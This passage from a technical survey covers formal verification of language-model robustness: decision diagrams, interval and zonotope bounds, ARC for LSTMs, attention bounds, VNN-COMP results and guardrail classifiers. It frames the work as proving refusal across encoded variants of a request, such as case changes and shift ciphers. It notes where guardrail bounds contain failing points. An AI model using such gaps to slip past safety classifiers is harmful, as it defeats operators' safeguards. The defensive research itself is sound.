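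Another exact shortcut applies to sets of outputs. The total probability of all responses that begin with "I can't help" is the probability that the model begins that way, so there is no need to sum over continuations. *Transducing Language Models* (2026) uses this to compute the total probability of all strings that a transducer maps to a given target. It separates prefixes whose continuations all qualify from the remaining strings, which need individual treatment. *Stochastic Estimation of Transduced Language Models* (2026) estimates the same totals by sampling. The shortcut could help with a refusal test that depends only on how a response begins, but it does not reduce the number of encodings to check, because the claim has to hold for each one.

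A developer can also build a model in which exact merging works. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that if two tokens have identical embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input), replacing one with the other does not change the model's internal states. If each character were one token and every capital letter had the same embedding as its lowercase form, all 1,048,576 strings in the running example would produce the same states, and 23 token steps would cover all the prompts. However, the model would also process "US" and "us" identically in all other text.

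## Merging model states with sound bounds

Exact merging fails in a transformer because two prefixes at the same diagram node almost always leave the model in different states. A verifier can still merge them if it stores a region at each node that contains every state the model could be in there. The region may also contain states that no string produces, but anything that holds for the whole region holds for every string. Merging this way adds no strings to the family, unlike merging in a relaxed diagram.

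Write $F_a(h)$ for the model's state after it reads the character $a$ in state $h$, and $\hat F_a(R)$ for a region that contains $F_a(h)$ for every $h$ in $R$. The verifier starts at the root with the model's initial state and computes the region of every other node $v$ from the nodes before it:

$$R(v) = \bigsqcup_{a:\,u \to v} \hat F_a(R(u)).$$

The symbol $\bigsqcup$ stands for a join, a region that contains all the regions it combines. If every state in the end node's region passes the test, so does every string in the family. The method takes one step per edge, or 43 steps for the running example in mixed case, while exact evaluation with a perfect cache takes 2,130,494 token steps.

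A toy model shows what this gains and loses. Its state is a single number $h$, which starts at 0 and changes with each letter to

$$h' = 0.5h + x,$$

where $x$ is 1 for a capital and 0 for a small letter. After three letters $h$ has eight possible values: 0, 0.25, 0.5 and so on up to 1.75. A verifier that uses intervals as regions gets [0, 1] after the first letter, [0, 1.5] after the second and [0, 1.75] after the third. After 20 letters there are more than a million possible values, but the verifier has computed only 20 intervals.

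Whether an interval is good enough depends on the test. Suppose a string passes if $h$ stays below some threshold. The interval then gives the right verdict for any threshold, because the model reaches both ends of the interval, 0 with "rev" and 1.75 with "REV". With a threshold of 1.8 every string passes, and with 1.7 "REV" fails. If the test instead forbids the value 0.6, the verifier raises a false alarm, because the interval contains 0.6 even though no three-letter string produces it.

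The verifier can remove the false alarm by splitting the node again. Separating the strings by their last letter gives the intervals [0, 0.75] and [1, 1.75]. Separating the lower group by its second letter gives [0, 0.25] and [0.5, 0.75]. Separating the [0.5, 0.75] group by its first letter leaves the single values 0.5 and 0.75. The verifier now has four regions instead of eight values, and none contains 0.6.

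### ARC: an early demonstration on LSTMs

Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2021), in *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs*, combined merging and regions in a program called ARC. ARC works on LSTMs, recurrent networks that were common in language processing before transformers. An LSTM reads one word at a time and updates a fixed-size state, $h_i = \mathrm{LSTM}(x_i, h_{i-1})$. The networks in this study classify film reviews, and ARC tries to prove that the label is correct for every variant of a review. This property is simpler than refusal because the output is a label rather than a text.

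ARC describes the variants in the language of patterns, replacements and limits that the same authors introduced in 2020. In one example, the sentence begins "to the movie". One rule deletes "to" or "the", and another changes "movie" to "film" or "movies". Each rule may apply at most once, so there are nine possible strings.

For each step, ARC stores the states that belong to one combination of three things: the number $i$ of words in the new text so far, the number $j$ of original words used up, and the list $c$ of how often each rule has applied. Suppose rule $k$ replaces $s_k$ words with $t_k$ words, and write $c - k$ for the list with one use of rule $k$ fewer. The set of states is then

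$$H^{c}_{i,j} = \{\mathrm{LSTM}(x_j, h) : h \in H^{c}_{i-1,\,j-1}\} \;\cup\; \bigcup_k \{\mathrm{LSTM}(z, h) : z \in f_k(x_{j-s_k+1} \dots x_j),\ h \in H^{c-k}_{i-t_k,\,j-s_k}\}.$$

The first part copies the next word unchanged. The second part applies each rule $k$ whose pattern matches, where $f_k$ gives the permitted replacements. For example, deleting one word from "to the" leaves either "to" or "the". Both have $i = 1$, $j = 2$ and one deletion, so ARC puts their states in one region and processes "movie" once for both.

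As in the automaton for typing errors, the same string can take several paths through these combinations. ARC still does not need a deterministic version of the automaton, because adding a state to a region that already contains it does not change the region.

The regions are boxes, with one interval for each number in the state. If the embeddings of "movie" and "film" were the single numbers 0.1 and 0.15, the interval [0.1, 0.15] would represent both words. To join two boxes, ARC takes the smallest box that contains them. Joining [1, 2] and [10, 12] gives [1, 12], most of which lies in neither original interval. Zhang and colleagues prove that the final box contains every state the variants can produce, and that the number of LSTM steps grows linearly with the length of the text for fixed rules and limits.

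ARC also uses the final box to train the network. The box gives an upper bound on the loss, a measure of how wrong the classification is, over all variants of a review. Training minimises a weighted combination of this bound and the ordinary loss. The bound's weight and the size of the synonym sets both start at zero. On the main dataset, they rise over the first 16 passes through the data and stay at their full values for 8 more.

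The main dataset, SST2, consists of sentences from film reviews, each labeled positive or negative. The table shows results for LSTMs when each of two rules may apply up to twice. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of test sentences for which ARC proves that the network labels every variant correctly. The second is the true percentage, which Zhang and colleagues found by running the network on every variant.

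| Training | Delete common words, use synonyms | Duplicate words, use synonyms | Delete common words, duplicate words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.6 / 68.9 | 0.5 / 55.1 | 1.2 / 65.2 |
| With random variants | 5.5 / 74.4 | 0.3 / 61.5 | 0.4 / 68.3 |
| With HotFlip's variants | 4.3 / 74.6 | 0.0 / 62.0 | 0.0 / 68.7 |
| With ARC | 72.5 / 77.0 | 55.4 / 64.0 | 69.4 / 74.6 |

Training with ARC made the networks more robust but lowered their accuracy on unchanged sentences by 2 to 4.4 percentage points. The first row matters more for a tester who receives a finished model. The ordinary network handled every variant correctly for 68.9 per cent of sentences, but ARC could prove this for only 4.6 per cent. Boxes are tight enough to be useful only if the developer has trained the network to keep them small.

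Tighter regions help with ordinary networks but are slow to compute. On 100 sentences with up to three synonyms, an older LSTM verifier called POPQORN certified 28 per cent for an ordinary network, while ARC certified 5 per cent. POPQORN took 12.7 minutes per sentence, and ARC took 0.17 seconds.

ARC scales well to large families. Zhang and colleagues took the network trained for duplications and synonyms and raised the limit on each from one to five. The largest family grew to about 10^10 strings, and the certified share fell from 63.7 to 41.7 per cent. Checking the whole test set took 3.6 minutes on average on one graphics card. Running every variant was feasible only up to a limit of three. At that limit, the true share was 61.9 per cent and the certified share was 49.5 per cent.

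On IMDB, a set of longer film reviews, ARC certified 77.8 per cent of reviews against one synonym replacement and 71.0 per cent against two. A 2019 method by Jia and colleagues, which trains for any number of replacements, certified 67.0 and 64.8 per cent. With a different synonym list and two replacements, ARC certified 79.6 per cent. SAFER, which tests thousands of random variants per review, certified 86.7 per cent, but its guarantee is only statistical.

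### Boxes over longer texts

In a recurrent network, the imprecision of one step carries over into the next. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, measured this effect in ordinary LSTMs and GRUs. They looked for the largest variation in a single word's embedding at which the box still proved that the classification stayed the same. This variation was at most about 0.01 per cent as large for a word 16 places from the end as for the last word, and from 128 places on the box proved nothing.

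One remedy is to split regions, as in the toy example. *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (Lin and Hong, 2026) splits them only at the steps that contribute most to the final bound, since splitting at every step would produce too many cases. Another remedy is to use zonotopes, regions that also record how the numbers in the state depend on each other. Xie and Alanwar found that zonotopes with enough detail still gave useful bounds at 1,024 places, but computing one bound took 48 to 71 seconds instead of about 0.4.

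#### When boxes lose nothing over time

State-space models, a newer type of recurrent model, have a simpler update. In a layer of Mamba, a well-known example, each number in the state follows

$$h_t = a_t h_{t-1} + u_t,$$

where $a_t$ lies between 0 and 1, and both $a_t$ and $u_t$ depend on the layer's recent inputs but not on the state. Even so, exact checks remain hard. In *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, Alsmann and Lange (2025) prove that deciding whether any input up to a given length makes such a model accept is NP-complete, if the permitted length counts towards the size of the problem.

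Suppose the factors $a_t$ are never negative and each number in the state is updated separately from the others. Xie and Alanwar prove that, given intervals for $a_t$ and $u_t$ at every step, repeating the update then produces the smallest box that contains all reachable states. The toy model $0.5h + x$ is a special case.

The result fails when the update rotates the state. In Xie and Alanwar's example the state is a pair of numbers, and

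$$h_t = 0.6\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} h_{t-1} + \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 \\ 0.5 \end{pmatrix} x_t, \qquad -\varepsilon \le x_t \le \varepsilon.$$

Each step turns the state by 45 degrees and shrinks it to about 85 per cent of its length, so it never gets further than about $4.7\varepsilon$ from the origin. But a square turned by 45 degrees only fits into an upright square that is about 1.41 times as wide. The box therefore grows by a factor of 0.85 × 1.41 = 1.2 at each step, and after $t$ steps it extends

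$$2.5\,\varepsilon\,(1.2^t - 1)$$

in each direction. After 23 steps, the length of the running example, this is about $163\varepsilon$. A disk doesn't change shape when it turns, and a verifier that uses disks keeps the bound of $4.7\varepsilon$ for any number of steps.

A developer can also prevent the growth during training. Thapliyal (2026), in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, trained a small linear classifier of toxic comments with a penalty that pushes the sum of the absolute values in each row of the update matrix below 1. In the rotating example, that sum is 1.2. Boxes certified 59 per cent of the correctly classified comments with the penalty and 41 per cent without it. These certificates cover changes of up to 0.0001 in each number of an embedding, which is less than a typical typing error causes. The rotating example contradicts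 Thapliyal's claim that boxes are exact for every linear model of this type.

Boxes can lose a lot of precision within each step even when they lose none over time. In Xie and Alanwar's ordinary models with non-negative factors, the bounds were about 500 to 178,000 times looser than the model's actual sensitivity to tiny changes. None of these models had a certificate for synonym replacements.

#### Certificates for every context over a set of tokens

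The toy model's state stays in the interval [0, 2], however many letters it reads, because 0.5 × [0, 2] + [0, 1] = [0, 2]. Xie and Alanwar compute a similar permanent region for whole state-space models. They choose a set of tokens, draw a box around all their embeddings, and use that box at every position of the context, which is the text before a document. They then run the model on the document, starting from the resulting region. This single calculation covers contexts of any length made of these tokens. For a request classifier, such a certificate would prove that putting text made of these tokens before the request cannot change the verdict.

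These certificates are rarely informative. Xie and Alanwar tested 61 trained models on film reviews, using the most frequent tokens of a neutral text as the set. When the set was a single token, so that the context only repeated it, models with fixed factors $a$ and training for certification had certificates for 53 to 94 per cent of reviews. Mamba and another model whose factors depend on the input averaged 5.3 per cent or less, even with such training. With eight tokens, no recurrent model exceeded 40 per cent, and most had no certificates. With 64 tokens, the share was at most 5 per cent, except for models that gave nearly every review the same label.

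One cause is that training used documents of at most 512 tokens. A model can satisfy a robustness objective on such short texts by making parts of its state change very slowly, so that the effect of a perturbation appears only in longer texts. Xie and Alanwar then trained new models with a bound that covers contexts of every length. With one repeated token, the certified share rose to 85.5 per cent for Mamba and 75.7 per cent for the other model, but with eight tokens it was still zero.

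If each character is a token, the running example in mixed case uses 23 different tokens (11 letters in two cases, plus the space). But its diagram allows at most two at any position, so the boxes can be much smaller than in a certificate for arbitrary contexts. Synonym replacement is a closer comparison, because each position has its own short list. One of the newly trained models classified 83.7 per cent of reviews correctly and had certificates for 72.2 per cent. Each certificate covered every combination of synonyms and any number of copies of a fixed passage in front of the review. All these models have only two layers of width 64, and the certificates do not cover inserted or deleted text.

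### What changes for transformers

The case for merging in transformers rests mostly on reasoning from their design, with one small experiment on a single layer. *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs* (Oren, Hassid and colleagues, 2024) describes a transformer as a recurrent network whose state, the cache, grows with every token. The region at a node therefore needs a separate box for each earlier position. Memory is not the obstacle, since lower and upper bounds for Llama-3.1-8B take 256 KiB per token, and separate regions for all 24 nodes of the running example would fit into 69 MiB.

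Regions can only be joined position by position if the caches have the same length. In the token diagram for "cat", the paths "ca" and "c|a" lead to the same node, but the first leaves one entry in the cache and the second leaves two. The "t" that follows is therefore either the second or the third token, and a transformer processes it differently in each case. Each node must therefore record the number of tokens so far as well as the position in the text. For a text of 23 characters, this raises the maximum from 24 nodes to 277, which is still manageable. The model would then process the fixed text after the request at most 23 times, once for each possible token count, instead of once for every string.

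The harder problem is that attention uses all earlier positions jointly, while the boxes describe each position separately. When the running example allows at most two capitals, one node after three letters represents "Rev", "rEv" and "reV". Each letter appears in both upper and lower case, so the three boxes together also allow "rev" and "REV". By the end of the sentence, the boxes cover all 1,048,576 forms instead of the permitted 211.

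For the family of all 1,048,576 forms, this loses no precision in the first layer, where each key depends only on its own token and position. In later layers a key also depends on the letters before it, so the boxes include combinations of keys that no string can produce. For example, they can pair the key of a small "r" with a later key that the model computes only after a capital "R" in that position. These combinations loosen the bounds from layer to layer, and bounding the attention weights loosens them further.

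Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2024), in *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN*, avoid storing all earlier keys by rewriting attention as a running average. Let $q$ be the query, the vector that the last token compares with each key $k_i$, and let $v_i$ be the values. Starting from $g_1 = q \cdot k_1$ and $f_1 = v_1$, they compute

$$g_i = \log\bigl(e^{g_{i-1}} + e^{q \cdot k_i}\bigr), \qquad f_i = f_{i-1} + \sigma(q \cdot k_i - g_{i-1})\,(v_i - f_{i-1}),$$

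where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The final $f_n$ is exactly the output of the attention step. Because $f_i$ and $g_i$ have a fixed size, ARC can merge them as it merges the states of an LSTM.

They tested this on SST2 with a one-layer transformer, allowing up to two duplicated words and two synonyms. When they trained the network with the method, they could certify 64.8 per cent of sentences, while the true share was 72.7 per cent. With ordinary training, they could certify 9.1 per cent. The network had no layer normalisation, a standard transformer component that rescales the vectors.

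The running average needs only one query because a one-layer classifier uses only the output at the last token. In a deeper model, every earlier position has its own query and needs its own running average, and the next layer uses all the results, so the state again grows with the length of the text.

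## Verifiers for transformers and the sizes they reach

ARC processes a text one token at a time and merges the states of different prefixes. Most verifiers for transformers instead use bound propagation, which encloses all the inputs in a set in a single region, covering every position of the text at once, and propagates that region through the network layer by layer. If the final region lies entirely on one side of the decision boundary, the network makes the same decision for every input in the set. A decision diagram affects this calculation only through the input region, and the usual regions keep little of the diagram's structure.

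### Intervals, lines and branches

The simplest version, interval bound propagation, keeps a lower bound $\ell$ and an upper bound $u$ for every number in the network. A linear layer computes $y = Wx + b$ with fixed weights. Each output is smallest when the inputs with positive weights are at their lower bounds and those with negative weights are at their upper bounds. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, write this as

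$$\ell_y = W^+\ell_x + W^-u_x + b, \qquad u_y = W^+u_x + W^-\ell_x + b,$$

where $W^+$ contains only the positive weights and $W^-$ only the negative ones.

Intervals are cheap to compute, but they don't record how numbers depend on each other. In Vorobyov and Ilyushin's example, $x_1$ and $x_2$ each lie between −1 and 1, and the network computes

$$y_1 = x_1 + x_2, \qquad y_2 = x_1 - x_2, \qquad z = y_1 + y_2.$$

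Both $y_1$ and $y_2$ lie in [−2, 2], so the interval for $z$ is [−4, 4]. This is twice as wide as the true range, which is [−2, 2] because $z$ equals $2x_1$. $y_1$ and $y_2$ can't both be 2, since the first requires $x_2 = 1$ and the second requires $x_2 = -1$. Such errors can multiply from layer to layer.

CROWN, a method from 2018, avoids this error by bounding each output with a linear function of the original inputs. In the example it finds $z = 2x_1$ and therefore the exact range. It still has to approximate the nonlinear steps. The most common one is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If $y$ lies between $\ell < 0$ and $u > 0$, then

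$$\lambda y \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(y) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-\ell}\,(y-\ell)$$

for any slope $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. A later version, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes of all neurons to make the final bound as tight as possible.

Suppose the network now computes $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(y_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(y_2)$, whose true maximum is 2. Intervals give an upper bound of 4. CROWN bounds each ReLU above by the line $y/2 + 1$, which gives $z \le x_1 + 2 \le 3$. Neither method can prove that $z$ stays below 2.5, although this is true.

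Branch-and-bound can finish the proof by splitting the problem into cases. If $y_1$ is negative, then $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(y_2) \le 2$. If $y_1$ is positive and $y_2$ is negative, then $z = y_1 \le 2$. If both are positive, then $z = 2x_1 \le 2$. With enough time, this method settles any such question about a ReLU network, but every split can double the number of cases, and the problem is NP-complete. In an example from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a leading verifier had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 questions about six image classifiers and ran out of time on 2,994 of them. The developers had trained these classifiers specifically to make certification easier.

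### From character choices to boxes

To apply these methods to text, the verifier has to turn a set of strings into a region of numbers. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, introduced a simple way to do this. They allowed each word of a film review to change to one of up to eight similar words. If $S_i$ is the list of words allowed at position $i$ and $\phi(w)$ is the embedding of word $w$, the box at that position has the bounds

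$$\ell_{ij} = \min_{w \in S_i} \phi(w)_j, \qquad u_{ij} = \max_{w \in S_i} \phi(w)_j$$

in each coordinate $j$. The median review had 10^31 variants and the largest number was 10^271, but the verifier needs only one box per word.

Jia and colleagues trained small classifiers to keep the resulting bounds tight and let them learn word vectors that fit well into boxes. With adversarially chosen substitutions, these classifiers labeled 75 per cent of the reviews correctly, compared with 8 per cent after ordinary training and 35 per cent after training on random variants.

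A box contains many points that are not embeddings of any permitted word. Suppose "r" has the embedding (0.1, 0.3) and "R" has (0.4, −0.2). The box around them also contains (0.4, 0.3), which takes one coordinate from each. Their convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains both points, is only the line segment between them. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) uses a convex hull for each position. This excludes corners such as (0.4, 0.3), but the hull still includes the points between the two embeddings, which don't represent any character.

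Both methods treat the positions independently, so they discard any rule that connects one position to another. The table shows the effect on "reveal the secret codes", assuming each character is one token. The fourth column counts the strings that become possible when each position keeps only its list of characters. The last column gives the fewest separate sets of lists needed to cover the family without adding any strings.

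| Encoding family | Strings | Diagram nodes | Strings with independent positions | Sets of lists needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any letter in either case | 1,048,576 | 24 | 1,048,576 | 1 |
| Repeated letters keep the same case | 2,048 | 186 | 1,048,576 | 32 |
| At most two capitals | 211 | 66 | 1,048,576 | 190 |
| Shift cipher | 26 | 574 | about 2 × 10^28 | 26 |
| Shift cipher, either case | 27,262,976 | 574 | about 2 × 10^34 | 26 |

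For the shift cipher, every letter of the alphabet is possible at every position, so the region also includes "recite the famous poems". A useful model should answer that request, so the check fails even if the model refuses all 26 encodings. The tester can instead check each shift separately. If each letter can also be upper or lower case, 26 runs of the verifier cover more than 27 million strings. But a small diagram can still need many boxes. If at most two letters can be capitals, each pair of letters needs its own run, and 190 runs save almost nothing over testing the 211 strings individually.

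Linear bounds can also keep the rule. CROWN's final bound is a sum with one term per position, and each term depends only on the token there. The best-path recurrence for diagrams can therefore find the bound's lowest value over the family in one pass. For example, suppose CROWN proves that the model's margin in favour of refusing is at least 3, minus 0.2 for each capital. If the verifier treats positions as independent, all 20 letters could be capitals, which gives a useless bound of −1. If the diagram allows at most two capitals, the pass gives 2.6. The verifier can compute the bounds for earlier layers in the same way, with two passes for each neuron. However, the linear approximations of the nonlinear steps remain loose.

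With real tokenisers, a verifier that uses one region per position also has to check strings with different numbers of tokens separately.

### Tighter bounds for attention

Attention is harder to bound than a linear layer because it multiplies numbers that all depend on the input. A query and a key give a score $s_j = q \cdot k_j$, and the softmax function turns the scores into the weights for the value vectors:

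$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_l e^{s_l}}.$$

A linear bound on a product $qk$ is a plane above or below a curved surface. If $q$ and $k$ both lie between −1 and 1, the planes $1 + q - k$ and $1 - q + k$ both lie above the surface. At $q = 1$ and $k = -1$ the product is −1, but the first plane has the value 3 and the second has −1. At $q = -1$ and $k = 1$ it is the other way round. An established verifier always uses the same plane. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, combine the two planes through the identity

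$$\min(a, b) = a - \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b).$$

They can then use the well-studied linear bounds for ReLU to find a better plane. One version of their method selects the plane by a fixed rule, and the other searches for a good one by gradient descent. They tested it on ten sentiment classifiers, including TinyBERT, a reduced version of BERT. Each input set was a small ball around the embeddings of selected words. The bounds were tighter than the established verifier's for most of the 1,400 tasks, but took longer to compute.

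For the softmax step, a verifier often has only an interval for each score. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) computes the exact minimum of $\sum_j c_j a_j$ over these intervals, where the $a_j$ are the softmax weights and the $c_j$ are any fixed coefficients. The sum is smallest when the tokens with the smallest coefficients have their highest scores and the others have their lowest. The verifier therefore sorts the tokens by coefficient and checks each possible dividing point between the two groups. For 23 tokens this gives 24 cases, compared with 2^23 = 8,388,608 combinations of highest and lowest scores.

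Using the exact minimum greatly increased the share of images certified for small models that distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. When each pixel could change by up to 0.03, CROWN certified 20.3 per cent of the correctly classified images, and the new method certified 77.8 per cent. But with all ten digits, the new method certified only 1.2 per cent.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also prove that no method that uses only the separate intervals can give a better bound, so any further improvement has to use connections between scores, or between scores and values. This limit matters more for longer inputs. In tests with artificial data, the average gap between the certified bound and the worst input they could find grew from 0.46 with four tokens to 0.54 with 128. The true margins also shrank, and from 32 tokens on the method certified none of the 600 cases.

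#### Exact results for lists of tokens

*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) keeps some of these connections by formulating the problem as a conic program, a type of optimisation problem with efficient solvers. The method covers one attention head at a time and bounds its output in a chosen direction. On every head of GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), its bounds were tighter than those of CROWN and α-CROWN, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. Ataei also proves that the error shrinks with the square of the perturbation size, whereas no such guarantee exists for CROWN on transformers. Without such a guarantee, a tester who gets a weak bound can't tell whether the model is fragile or the method is imprecise.

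Ataei's results on complexity are more relevant to encoding families. If the query and keys can vary continuously within boxes, finding the exact worst case is NP-hard even for two tokens. But if each token comes from a list of possible substitutes, the exact worst case is easy to compute. To see why, fix the query and let $s_j(x)$ be the score and $h_j(x)$ the value, in the chosen direction, of token $x$ at position $j$. The head's output exceeds a threshold $t$ exactly when

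$$\sum_j e^{s_j(x_j)}\,\bigl(h_j(x_j) - t\bigr) > 0.$$

The verifier can pick the token that maximises each term separately, then adjust $t$ until the maximum total is zero. In the running example the last token is either "s" or "S", so there are two queries. Solving one 23-term equation for each query gives the exact worst case over all 1,048,576 strings.

Decision diagrams fit this calculation well, though Ataei does not discuss them. The condition is again a sum with one term per position, so the best-path recurrence can also find the exact worst case for a family with rules such as "at most two capitals". Exact verification of a single head in the first layer therefore takes little computation when the diagram is small. After that layer, the vector at each position depends on all the earlier tokens, so each position no longer has a short list of possible vectors.

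### Competition results and computing limits

The annual competition VNN-COMP compares general-purpose verifiers on the same networks and hardware. α,β-CROWN, which combines CROWN with branch-and-bound, has won every year since 2021. In 2025, NeuralSAT came second and PyRAT third (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). In 2026, α,β-CROWN scored 2,344 of 2,400 possible points in the main track and solved 3,164 of its 3,373 problems. A new tool, Vibecheck, came second and solved 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

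Most of the competition's networks process images, sensor readings or other fixed-size inputs, so these high scores do not show that verifiers are close to handling language models. The largest network, the image classifier VGG-16, has 138 million parameters, slightly more than GPT-2 small. But it contains no attention, and in some of its verification problems only a single pixel may change.

The two vision transformers in the ViT benchmark have between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters and two or three layers. The developers replaced layer normalisation with a simpler operation to make verification easier. For each image, a verifier has 100 seconds to prove that the label stays the same when every pixel may change by up to 1/255 of the full brightness range.

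The only language benchmark, safeNLP, covers questions about whether a chatbot is human and requests for medical advice. Its designers generated variants of each sentence, ran them through a language model to get sentence embeddings, and drew a 30-dimensional box around the results. A separate network with about 4,000 parameters classifies the embeddings, and the verifier checks only this network. A proof covers every point in the box, but not variants whose embeddings lie outside it.

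Verifiers can also be wrong. In the competition, Ladner and colleagues counted 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, 955 from an unfinished tool called Agate, and one from α,β-CROWN. Rounding is one difficulty, because the proofs usually assume exact arithmetic but the networks run with limited precision. The organisers' long-term goal is for verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check.

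#### Splitting the work across graphics cards

Memory also limits the verification of large networks, because CROWN has to store its linear bounds as well as the model's weights. A single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 outputs has about 4 GB of weights. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried two ways of splitting the work between two graphics cards. One of them, dividing both the weights and the bounds, reduced the peak memory per card from 26.8 to 13.5 GB. In deeper networks, however, this method has to use intervals for some intermediate steps, and its bounds differed from ordinary CROWN's by up to 5.6 in a four-layer network and up to 792 in a six-layer one.

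The other method divides only the weights between cards and assembles each layer when it is needed. It gave exactly the same bounds as a calculation on one card and reduced peak memory by 34 to 39 per cent on wide networks. Combined with branch-and-bound, it also completed a proof for an image classifier with about 3.8 million parameters. In that setting, most of the memory went to the adjustable slopes for individual neurons, which this method does not divide. More cards can therefore allow larger calculations, but they don't tighten the bounds.

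### How far the certificates reach into language models

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, certify properties of attention in BERT-tiny and two versions of GPT-2. One property is that a head still gives the most weight to the same token when all the embeddings change slightly. The regions they use can include curved dependencies between numbers and so can represent the product of queries and keys exactly. To keep the description from growing at each layer, they approximate the earlier layers with a linear function around the original input and add a term for the error.

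Earlier researchers had identified two heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small as detecting repeated words. When each embedding coordinate could change by 0.0005, one head kept its target in all 60 test sentences and the other in only 1.7 per cent of them. At 0.002, the method certified neither head on any sentence. For GPT-2 medium, with 355 million parameters, it certified 41.1 per cent of cases, while a search for counterexamples suggests that up to 90.9 per cent might be certifiable. Each input took about 45 minutes.

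These certificates do not yet cover changes to the text, even of one letter. Zhang, Huang and colleagues estimate that a change of 0.001 to 0.002 is only 3 to 7 per cent of the distance to the nearest other token, so the certified region around each embedding contains no other token. For deeper layers, the error term is an estimate from samples with a safety factor, rather than a proven bound. They found no counterexample in 450 tests. They also give a proven bound on the error, but it is looser than the estimate.

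They also tried a region built from five paraphrases of the same sentence, which is closer to an encoding family. In the first layer of BERT-tiny, one head kept the same most-attended token in 43 to 57 per cent of cases and the other in 0 to 57 per cent, depending on the set of paraphrases. The two heads had looked equally stable with the small boxes.

Ladner and Althoff start from a more realistic input set, in which every word may change to one of its synonyms. They study replacement networks, which researchers train to imitate part of a language model in a more interpretable form, and want to prove that a replacement stays close to the original for all synonyms. Verifiers cannot yet carry the full input region through the model, because the bounds become too loose and the model is too large for one calculation. Ladner and Althoff therefore ran sample variants through the model and drew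 a new region around the resulting states at each layer. Their proofs cover everything in these regions, but a variant they didn't sample might produce a state outside them.

In layer 1 of GPT-2, they proved that one type of replacement typically differs from the original by less than 1 in each coordinate. The proven differences grew in later layers. The largest differences found by direct search grew too, so loose bounds were not the only cause. Retraining a replacement in layer 6 reduced its proven difference by about 90 per cent.

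Ladner and Althoff propose verifying the whole model one block at a time. If each block's output region fits inside the region assumed for the next, the separate proofs combine into one. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the regions they used were still about five times too small. Some claims also cannot be proved because they are false. For example, replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's next-token prediction in 21 per cent of cases.

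The table summarises what each method covers.

| Work | Model or part covered | Input set | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | small text classifiers | similar words at each position | correct label | 75% accuracy under adversarial substitutions |
| Liu and colleagues | ten sentiment classifiers, including TinyBERT | small balls around word embeddings | same label | tighter bounds on most of 1,400 tasks |
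| Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi | small attention models for images | each pixel changed by up to 0.03 | zero or one recognised correctly | 77.8% certified, against 20.3% with CROWN |
| Ladner and colleagues | networks with up to 138 million parameters | mostly boxes around fixed-size inputs | varies by benchmark | best tool solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems |
| Vorobyov and Ilyushin | image classifier with about 3.8 million parameters | small changes to an image | same label | one complete proof using two graphics cards |
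| Ataei | single heads of GPT-2 small | small changes to a head's input | output of the head in one direction | bounds typically 4 to 20 times tighter than CROWN's |
| Zhang, Huang and colleagues | attention in GPT-2 medium, 355 million parameters | boxes too small to contain another token | same most-attended token | 41.1% certified, using an estimated error term |
| Ladner and Althoff | separate layers of GPT-2 and other models | regions around sampled states | replacement network stays close to the original | difference typically below 1 in layer 1, larger later |

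### Guardrail classifiers

Many services use a guardrail classifier, a separate model that screens prompts for harmful content. Verification should be easier here than for a chatbot, because the output is a single score rather than text. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) trained three such classifiers from BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B and studied them in *Beyond Red-Teaming*. In each, a transformer turns the prompt into a vector $x$, and a final layer computes the score $\sigma(w \cdot x + b)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The service blocks the prompt if the score exceeds a threshold $\tau$.

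They verify only this final layer, for which intervals give an exact answer. In a box with bounds $\ell$ and $u$, the lowest score is $\sigma(z_{\min})$, where

$$z_{\min} = \sum_i \min(w_i\ell_i,\, w_iu_i) + b.$$

If this score is above the threshold, the classifier blocks every prompt whose vector lies in the box. The calculation takes one step per coordinate, even for an eight-billion-parameter model.

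Kezins and colleagues defined the boxes by running 10,000 toxic sentences through each classifier and enclosing the resulting vectors. They tried one large box, with its axes rotated to fit the data, and several smaller boxes around clusters of similar vectors. Every configuration contained a failure for all three classifiers, including at a lower threshold that had caught all 100 toxic sentences in an evaluation set.

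Such a failure may not correspond to any text. Suppose two harmful prompts have the vectors (1, 3) and (3, 1), and the classifier blocks a prompt if its two coordinates add up to more than 3. It blocks both prompts, since the coordinates of each add up to 4. But the box around them also contains (1, 1), whose coordinates add up to 2. That point takes one coordinate from each prompt, and there may be no prompt that produces it. The number of prompts up to a given length is finite, while a box contains infinitely many points, so most points in the box match no prompt up to that length. Kezins and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot convert a failing point back into text.

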